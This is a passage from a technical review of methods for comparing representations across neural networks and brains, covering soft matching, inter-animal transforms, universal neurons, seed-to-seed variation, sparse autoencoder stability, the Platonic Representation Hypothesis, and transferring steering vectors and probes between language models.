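where P_ij is the weight linking unit i in one system to unit j in the other. Each row of P sums to 1/N_x and each column to 1/N_y, where N_x and N_y are the numbers of units. For systems of equal size, the best P is an ordinary one-to-one matching, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs.

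A simpler rule pairs every unit with its best partner and allows partners to be reused, but it favours large systems. Khosla and Williams give the example of two systems, X and Y, with three units each and nothing in common, and a third system, Z, that contains all six units. Under the simpler rule, X and Y each match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5, because each lacks counterparts for half of Z's units.

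### Too strict or too loose

A class of mappings that is too strict misses real similarities, as one-to-one matching does with the rotated units. This problem is unavoidable when comparing human brains, because the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people.

If the allowed mappings are too flexible, almost any two systems will match. For example, a nonlinear network could learn to compute a model's third layer from its second, because the model itself does that. The mapping would succeed even though the two layers have different functions.

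Even linear maps can seem too flexible. Khosla and Williams compared four image-recognition networks with fMRI responses in three streams of the visual system. Linear regression from network to brain barely distinguished the networks or the streams. With soft matching, a stricter method, convolutional networks fitted the ventral stream (which supports object recognition) better than transformers did, and all four networks fitted that stream better than the other two. Such results suggested a trade-off in which flexible maps predict responses well but are worse than strict maps at distinguishing mechanisms.

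### Letting the population decide

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that there is no such trade-off. They propose choosing the class of mappings based on how members of a population differ from one another. Their "inter-animal transform class" is the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members as accurately as possible. If mapping one healthy mouse's brain onto another's takes more than reordering neurons, it is unreasonable to reject a model of the mouse brain for needing more than that too.

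The definition also implies that researchers should map in both directions. A network might represent everything that a brain region does, plus much that the region doesn't. The network would then predict the region's responses very well, but the region could not predict the network's.

Thobani and colleagues first tested their idea on simulated subjects, in which they could record every unit. They trained copies of AlexNet, a small image-recognition network, that differed only in the random seed for the starting weights and the order of the training data. To make the units more like neurons, they added noise and used the softplus activation function, σ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU. They fitted mappings between the copies on 8,000 images and tested them on another 2,000.

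Linear regression predicted one copy's activity from another's only moderately well in the middle layers, but it worked much better on the values each unit computes just before applying softplus. These values were close to linearly related across copies at every layer. Softplus disrupted the relationship, and the next layer's weighted sums largely restored it. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation "zippering".

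The rotated units show why this happens. In system 1, a large object has activity (1, 0), and an object that is both large and dim has activity (1, −1). In system 2, these become (0.71, −0.71) and (0, −1.41). After both systems apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, system 1 has (1, 0) for both objects, while system 2 has (0.71, 0) for the first and (0, 0) for the second. No mapping can now predict system 2 from system 1, although a rotation related them perfectly before ReLU.

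Softplus loses less information because it never becomes completely flat, so a researcher can invert it. Thobani and colleagues' "zippering transform" does this in three steps: it inverts softplus in the first network, applies a fitted linear map, and reapplies softplus to predict the second network. Leaving out a scaling constant, the prediction for one unit is

ŷ = σ(θ · σ⁻¹(x)), with σ⁻¹(y) = ln(eʸ − 1)

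where x is the first network's activity and θ is the list of fitted weights. This predicted activity substantially better than linear regression. A seven-layer nonlinear network trained on a million images did not do much better still, so the zippering transform is probably close to the best possible accuracy.

### Specificity

A good class should also keep different layers apart. Thobani and colleagues measure this with a silhouette score. For layer i of one network,

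s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks, and b is its average dissimilarity to other layers. A score near 1 means that the class matches corresponding layers and separates the rest.

A class can fail by being too strict or too loose. In an invented example, a class with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.75. A very strict class makes even corresponding layers look different, so it might give a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, which lowers the score to 0.22. A very loose class might give a = 0.18 and b = 0.5, for a score of 0.64.

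The results followed this pattern. The zippering transform had higher specificity than linear regression, soft matching or RSA. Soft matching predicted poorly and had low specificity. It even gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4. The seven-layer network predicted about as well as the zippering transform but distinguished less clearly between layers.

The absence of a trade-off partly results from how this measure is defined, because a mapping class that predicts corresponding layers badly has a high value of a and therefore a low score. Someone who wants to know whether two networks have the same individual neurons would not count soft matching's low scores as a failure. The comparison with the seven-layer network is more informative, because both methods predicted equally well but only one distinguished the layers.

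### Mice and people

Neuroscientists usually record firing rates, which correspond to activity after the nonlinear function, and they don't know the function's exact form. Thobani and colleagues therefore used an approximate version of the transform for real brains. It reshapes each neuron's responses towards a normal distribution, then applies a linear map and an exponential function, in that order.

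On electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that viewed 118 stimuli, soft matching predicted a held-out mouse's responses worst, linear regression did substantially better, and the approximate transform did best. Soft matching was also worse at separating brain areas. The small number of stimuli limited all the predictions, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

For humans, the researchers used fMRI responses from seven visual areas to 1,000 photos. Linear regression had the best accuracy and specificity, and the zippering transform was about as accurate. A voxel combines the activity of so many neurons that it may hide the effect of any one neuron's nonlinear function. Regressions that favour a few large weights, stricter than ordinary regression but looser than soft matching, did worse on both measures. The photos were too few to train a large nonlinear network,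 so a more flexible mapping than a linear one might still predict better.

Thobani and colleagues also repeated the comparison in which soft matching had distinguished four networks and linear regression had not. Regression run in both directions separated the networks more than soft matching did. The earlier failure therefore seems to have come from mapping only from network to brain, not from the flexibility of linear maps. In the brain-to-network direction, however, a unit may be unpredictable only because nobody recorded the neurons that carry the same information.

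The study compared only a few known methods, so it can't establish that any of them is the strictest class that works. Thobani and colleagues suspect the true class is stricter than the zippering transform and allows only some linear mixtures of units. They also acknowledge that networks with different seeds may not vary the way brains do. The class depends on the population, so one that works for copies of AlexNet may be too strict or too loose for language models from different companies.

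### Why neurons have favoured axes

The right class of mappings for a transformer may also depend on where in the model the researcher looks. If nothing nonlinear happens between two layers, the second layer can undo a rotation of the first layer's activity, so no set of axes is special. But a neuron applies its nonlinear function along its own axis, so rotating the activity before this step changes the result, as the ReLU example shows. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

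*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides evidence that the nonlinear function is responsible. It replaces the usual activation functions with ones that favour different directions, and after training the activity clusters around the new directions instead of the old ones.

Different networks also tend to learn similar axes. Khosla and Williams took pairs of image-recognition networks and gradually rotated one network's activity away from its own units. The soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, for networks that differed in seed, architecture or training data. If the networks shared only the arrangement of their activity patterns, the score would have stayed the same.

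Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that in an idealised case a linear match forces a one-to-one match. A ReLU unit creates a kink, a sudden change in slope, where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove a kink. If two networks are exactly linearly related at two successive layers, their kinks must therefore coincide, and each unit that matters must have a counterpart in the other network. The share of matched units is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of that design needs for the task. If a task needs at least 300 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 30% must match.

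Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of transform class matters little when the task is hard enough. Thobani and colleagues' results suggest that it still matters in practice, because soft matching did poorly even though their networks were close to linearly related before each nonlinear function. The two findings are compatible, since the networks' linear match was only approximate and some of their units may not have been needed for the task.

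In transformers, a linear match between neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear function, is also almost no evidence that two models have the same neurons. In the smallest GPT-2, the 3,072 neurons in a feed-forward block all take weighted sums of the same 768 numbers from the residual stream. If the residual streams of two such models are linearly related, their neurons' inputs will generally be too, whatever the neurons do, so the match is evidence about the residual stream.

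### The residual stream

There is less reason to expect the residual stream to favour particular axes, because a finished model could work just as well with it rotated. But training may still favour some axes. Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately, so the result can depend on the choice of axes.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for such a preference in 12 language models. They recorded the models' activity for 627 sentences, matched each unit in one model to its most strongly correlated unit in another, and measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching. They then repeated this after rotating one model's activity at random.

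The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs of models. Two models that differed only in their seed had a higher correlation, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by about the same amount. The models' own axes also predicted voxels in people's language regions better than rotated axes did, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another.

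De Varda and colleagues call the models' own axes "partially canonical" because the best possible rotation gave a closer match. A rotation or linear map still seems the better choice for the residual stream for most purposes, because single coordinates match poorly and random axes do almost as well.

### Are single neurons worth matching?

One-to-one matching is more attractive if each neuron has a recognisable job, and several studies from late 2026 suggest that most do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. According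 to *Media Monitor* (2026), the Stanford researcher Chris Potts dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch.

More systematic evidence followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the essay, found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, though some had several. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but more neurons in total, about 20 times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

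In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons can still respond to unrelated inputs. One in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Matching neurons by correlation compares only when they are active, so it could miss a neuron in another model that also promotes "John" but responds to different texts.

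These studies make a good case for examining individual neurons, but a neuron can be easy to interpret and still have no counterpart in another model. Cammarata found, for example, that one neuron in small image-recognition networks responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. A one-to-one matching cannot link the general car neuron to all the specific ones, but a linear map can, by adding up their responses.

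### The same features in different mixtures

One-to-one scores can also be low because two networks combine the same features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated the size of this effect in a simple case. If each unit in one network represents a single feature, and each unit in the other mixes n independent features equally, the best match between them has a correlation of

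1/√n

This is 0.71 for two features, as in the 45-degree example, and 0.58 for three.

To see whether training produces such mixtures, they trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair differed only in their seed but arranged their shared features differently. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, sharply raised the soft matching score for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The autoencoders lowered the score for networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks in each pair had stored mostly different features.

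Full-sized image-recognition networks gave similar but less consistent results. Comparing autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the score at both layers tested in a vision transformer. In a convolutional network, it raised the score at a deep layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. The autoencoder's errors may have outweighed any benefit at the intermediate layer.

Linear maps can remix features, so overlap should affect them less. Longon and colleagues found that one network's autoencoder features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predictions were usually worse with autoencoder features on both sides than with neurons on both sides.

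The full-sized networks have no known list of true features, so an autoencoder might raise scores by building new features instead of separating existing ones. If Cammarata is right that most neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, the gains may partly come from splitting broad neurons into narrower ones. A low one-to-one score therefore does not show that two models represent different things. A researcher should also try a rotation or a linear map. If either predicts new data well, the models probably share the information but divide it differently among their units.

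## How much do AI models differ when only the random seed changes?

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two networks that differ only in their seed are about as alike as separately trained networks can be. Any feature that differs between them will probably differ at least as much between models from different companies.

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) treated networks with different random seeds like participants in an experiment. They trained ten copies each of two image-recognition networks to sort small photos into ten categories. Copies of the same design saw the same photos in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They reached similar accuracy, ranging from 84.4% to 85.9% for All-CNN-C and from 77.6% to 79.0% for the other design.

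The researchers then used RSA to compare the copies layer by layer, measuring the distances between all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 test photos. They squared the correlation between two copies' distances to measure consistency, which is the share of the variance in one copy's distances that the other's explain. Consistency was high in the first layer but fell in deeper ones, to as low as 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in the other design. In ten copies of AlexNet, trained on a much larger collection of photos, the lowest figure was 62%. Changing the starting weights lowered consistency about as much as training the networks on separate photos of the same categories.

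Networks that differed only in their random seed mostly disagreed about how similar individual photos were to each other. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category and compared the distances between those averages, consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 88%. Training rewards a network for separating cats from lorries, but it doesn't determine which two cats should be close together. Consistency was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as the networks became more accurate.

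Some of the disagreement came from the choice of distance measure. The 44% figure uses correlation distance, which is sensitive to any fixed pattern present in every response. With Euclidean distance, consistency in the same layer was 74%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised consistency between the copies from 44% to about 65%.

Mehrer and colleagues advise neuroscientists to study groups of networks, because a single network may match the brain well or badly by chance. But training networks from several seeds accounts for only one source of chance variation. In Leutenegger's comparison of networks with V1, the choice of photos affected the results more than the seed did.

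*Visual perception of liquids* reports much closer agreement, with very similar activity across 100 copies of one network design trained with different starting weights and data orders. But the study measured similarity with CKA, which gives most weight to the largest components of the activity. CKA could easily miss differences in how networks arrange individual images, where Mehrer and colleagues found most of the disagreement.

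### Neurons that recur across seeds

RSA and CKA compare whole layers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual neurons recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they then found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others.

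With tens of thousands of candidates, even a neuron with no real counterpart will correlate with something. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing the other copy's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. A neuron's excess correlation is

excess_i = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in the small version. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, and most were easy to interpret. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text.

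Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold, yet it greatly affects how many neurons count as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. The threshold also excludes many partial matches, such as neurons that combine the same features in different mixtures. Most neurons therefore lack a close counterpart, but the copies may still represent many of the same things.

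Universal neurons appeared early in training, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, had minimal effect. That would mean about 6% of the neurons account for nearly all of the feed-forward blocks' effect on predictions, which is surprising enough to need replication. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so the result may be due more to that layer than to universality.

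### Five ways for components to correspond

A component can recur across models even when its activity has no close match. Trott proposes five axes along which parts of two models may correspond, based on how neurophysiologists compare cells by their function, timing and connections.

| Axis | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Function | A component that does the same job |
| Development | The point in training at which the component appears |
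| Position | The same layer, or the same relative depth |
| Relation | The component's connections to other components |
| Configuration | The region of weight space or activity space it occupies |

Induction heads do well on the first four. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. These heads exist in models of many sizes, develop similarly during training, tend to lie at similar relative depths, and depend on a head that attends to the previous token.

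Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads, using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released nine seeds for each of several sizes. The study covered models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters at 16 points in training. Each model read ten stories of about 1,000 words. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score was

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_i A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

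where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the one before it. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model as training progressed.

Timing was very consistent. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance in the top scores. The curves of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of different sizes at 0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence of consistent timing than the shared onset at about 1,000 steps, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly.

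The position of the heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat to be in the middle layers. A researcher looking for a previous-token head in a new model can therefore better predict when it will form than where.

Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier, and their top scores rose faster and higher. The higher peak may be partly due to the method, because larger models have more heads and the top score among many heads is likely to be higher than the top score among a few. Trott measured where the heads direct their attention but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore shows that the heads behave similarly, but not that they have the same function, which is the first axis.

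### When the instrument has a seed too

Previous-token heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with its own random seed. Two SAEs can therefore learn different features from the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much such SAEs differ.

They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activity in the same order, changing only the seed. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so the researchers matched them across each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. They did this twice, once using the weights that detect the features and once using the weights that write them back. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

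Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Features that recurred were easier to interpret on average, but some of the unique ones had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

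The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. SAEs that penalise total activity were more stable than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful description of a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that don't recur. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other SAEs that contained a similar one. The average share was 0.75, but most features recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

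The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of them responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction also harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity.

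Although the individual features didn't recur, together they covered closely matching parts of the activity space in different SAEs. These parts were smaller than those covered by the stable features. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region by its three axes, and another uses a direction midway between them. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each axis, so it matches none of them at a threshold of 0.7, even though both SAEs describe the same region. The axes of hyperalignment's common space are ambiguous for a similar reason.

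An interpretability researcher can mistake this instability for a difference between models, just as a neuroscientist can mistake scan noise for a difference between people. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between SAEs trained on different models is not evidence that the models differ. Researchers can guard against this mistake by training at least two SAEs on each model and checking whether features differ more between models than within one. Ladwig and colleagues did the equivalent for brains by comparing two maps of the same person before interpreting differences between people.

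The comparison with scan noise is limited because random error in a scan shrinks as data accumulate, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that many unstable features reflect a choice between equally good descriptions, which more data may not settle. It may therefore be better to compare the regions that features span than the individual features.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

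Neuroscientists average scans to make a group map, so it might seem natural to average the weights of several networks to make a typical one. With separately trained networks this usually fails, because the same weight belongs to units with different jobs. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show why:

Network A: f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Network B: f(x) = −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x)

Networks A and B both return x for any input x and differ only in the order of their units. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 in network A and both −1 in network B. Averaging the networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Averaging working models can produce one that fails, as it did for the simulated neurons whose average conductances gave the wrong firing pattern.

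If a researcher swaps B's units before averaging, the result is network A again. For a whole layer, this means looking for the reordering P that makes the two weight matrices as similar as possible:

choose P to minimise ‖W_A − P W_B‖²

This is the problem hyperalignment addresses, but with reorderings instead of rotations. In a deep network, the reordering for each layer can't be found independently, because reordering the units in one layer also reorders the inputs to the next.

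*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) as evidence that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights often reach solutions that are equivalent once their units are reordered. It also cites methods for merging separately trained networks of the same architecture into one that keeps some of the abilities of each.

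Reordering works perfectly in the two-unit example because every unit has an exact counterpart. Few GPT-2 neurons have even a close counterpart, so averaging after reordering would still combine most of them with a poor match. Another problem is that the axes of the residual stream may differ between transformers. Averaging is much safer for models fine-tuned from the same parent.

### Do larger models converge?

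Even if different seeds lead small networks to different solutions, larger networks might become more alike. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this model the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

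"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The first reason also fits the results of Mehrer and colleagues, whose networks had only one narrow task and so could each arrange individual photos differently.

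To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model treats as similar. For each of n inputs, they found its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, then calculated

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in model A. Among 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks were more alike. The researchers then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching images to vision models. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16. With ten neighbours per input, that is fewer than two in common. Chance would give about 0.01 for the 1,024 pairs in the test, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours still differ.

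Huh and colleagues prove that certain idealised learners converge, whatever kind of input they receive. The proof requires each kind of input to contain the same information about the world, and they accept that captions and images don't. Their argument doesn't apply to specialised systems, which may do better with a representation that suits only one task.

### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can seem more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. CKA rises by chance when models have many units relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

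To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recalculated the best score each time. If τ is a score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

corrected = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. An observed score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

CKA between language and vision models correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence they are converging on the overall arrangement of inputs.

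*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions comparisons based on nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. With millions of images, its nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make. As the researchers increased the set from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, so the models' neighbours match in broad category but not in finer distinctions. Recent language models also didn't continue the upward trend when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued on the benchmarks Huh and colleagues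 had used.

Two studies from the autumn disagree about what the corrected scores mean. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading, because the local measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, ignores exact distances and the global one, CKA, doesn't. They compared models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, because this measure is global but also ignores exact distances. Better models shared more of these links even after correction. The trend weakened both locally and globally when the researchers also required the distances to agree.

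Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this tree isn't a very independent test. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links the models shared. They also challenge the correction of CKA, arguing that taking the best score over all layers can remove a real trend because the chance level rises with the model's effective number of dimensions. When they instead corrected CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the language model, the trend with model size kept its direction. Shi and colleagues therefore consider global convergence an open question.

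*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) is more confident, calling the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it accepts that researchers don't agree on what models are converging towards. The evidence supports some convergence between text and images, at least on broad categories, but it is too weak to establish a single shared representation.

The case is stronger for models that receive the same kind of input. In Koepke and colleagues' largest sets, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. Six language models from different families also arranged captions within a single category very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

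## Can features and explanations be carried from one AI model to another?

Two language models can represent the same texts as similar but encode them along different axes. A feature's direction in one model therefore has to be mapped into the other model's space before it can be used there. Hyperalignment addresses the same problem between different people's brains, and AI researchers have begun to use similar methods on models.

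A good translation has to work on inputs that were not used to fit it. It also has to beat a control map, such as one fitted after shuffling the item pairings. Before claiming that the second model uses a feature, a researcher should change the feature in that model and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) includes all of these checks. It starts with directions that steer a model towards particular words. It fits a rotation between two models on some of the words and tests it on words with different stems, so that fitting on "swim" can't improve the result for "swimming". It then steers the second model with the translated directions and compares them with the model's own directions, random directions, and directions from a rotation fitted on mismatched words. Most other studies leave out at least one of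 these steps.

### One rotation between two models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that separately trained transformers of the same design differ mainly by a rotation of the residual stream. McCann tested this on two kinds of model. The first is a toy transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested in a string, with 104,448 parameters and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The second is Pythia-70m, a language model with about 71 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 numbers, in nine versions trained from different random seeds.

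For each pair of seeds, McCann ran the same inputs through both models and fitted the best rotation between their activity. The test was whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model could rebuild the other's activity, measured by explained variance:

EV = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (total variance)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. On Pythia, average scores ranged across layers from −2.11 to 0.75 without the rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 with it. In toy models with independent starting weights, scores ranged from −1.53 to −0.58 without the rotation and from 0.965 to 0.987 with it.

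These scores are less impressive than they look, because McCann found that random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity also scored 0.94 to 0.98 when fed to the toy model's SAE. A rotation could therefore score well just by lining up the directions in which activity varies most, even if it matched individual tokens badly.

A stricter check tests whether the same features are active on the same tokens. On Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. The rotation recovers some real correspondence, but even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variance unexplained.

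McCann doesn't describe testing the rotation on separate text, but overfitting is probably a minor problem. If the fit used all 65,536 tokens in the Pythia sample, the best rotation between two sets of pure noise would give a correlation of only about 0.07.

Two models with matching activity can still use different mechanisms. McCann tried to align the toy models' weights as well, by reordering and rotating them, but did not get a close match. After the best alignment, the effects of ablating components in one model predicted the effects in another with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69.

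### Is the rotation random?

McCann claims that the rotation is random, in the sense that every rotation is equally likely. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis in place. For a rotation R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace of a random rotation is usually close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia. The average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R, which give its rotation angles, also had the distribution expected of a random rotation.

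The result is plausible, because the residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary. But these tests can't distinguish R from a random reordering of the axes, which would also lie about √(2d) from the identity and have eigenvalues spread around the circle. McCann ruled out a reordering by finding the one nearest to R, which was only about 7% closer to R than the identity was, as expected for a random matrix. The tests could still miss a slight preference for particular axes, like the one de Varda and colleagues found.

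A common similarity score does not detect the rotation. Researchers often train an SAE on each of two models and compare the decoder directions, which write features back into the activity. McCann's Pythia models look nearly identical by this measure. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best match's similarity averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann attributes this to the score covering only the decoder, while the encoder, which detects features, fails on the other model.

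That explanation seems incomplete. Decoder directions have to rebuild a model's activity, so if a random rotation separates two models' activity, it should separate their decoder directions too. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. Paulo and Belrose found much lower agreement even between SAEs trained on the same model, although they used a stricter standard. McCann's SAEs may all have started with the same weights and changed little during training, which would make their decoders similar whatever the models had learned. Training them from different starting weights would show whether this is the reason.

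### Steering a second model

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more positive. They usually compute it by taking the model's average activity on one set of texts and subtracting its average activity on a contrasting set.

McCann writes in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the experiments applied the vectors without rotating them. In Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the predictions of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure has no sign, so it shows that the vectors disrupted the other models, but not whether they had the opposite effect. McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists better steering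 with rotated vectors as a prediction.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested translated vectors directly. It took vectors that change the language of Gemma-2-2B's answers and translated them for use in the larger Gemma-2-9B. For some languages, the translated vector worked about as well as the larger model's own, but for others it barely worked. An average over languages would therefore describe few of them well, much as a group map can describe few individual brains well.

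These translations use a linear map with an offset, h_B ≈ M h_A + b, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activity on the same text. A steering vector is a difference between two activity vectors, so the offset cancels:

(M h₁ + b) − (M h₂ + b) = M(h₁ − h₂)

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) carries vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family, and it adds the offset anyway. This shifts every translated vector in the same direction, whatever the vector is for.

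The most careful test between model families is Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). They moved steering vectors for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They also moved probes, which are directions used to detect a concept without changing anything.

Probes and steering vectors need different translations. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A but doubles the first, so that (x, y) in A becomes (2x, y) in B. Adding (1, 1) to A's activity then corresponds to adding (2, 1) to B's. But a probe that computes x + y in A has to halve B's first number before adding the second, so its direction in B is (0.5, 1). In general,

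steering vector: δ_B = M δ_A

probe: w_B = Nᵀ w_A

where M maps A's activity to B's and N maps B's to A's. With a rotation, the two rules give the same answer, so Sadeghi and Becker used one as a control.

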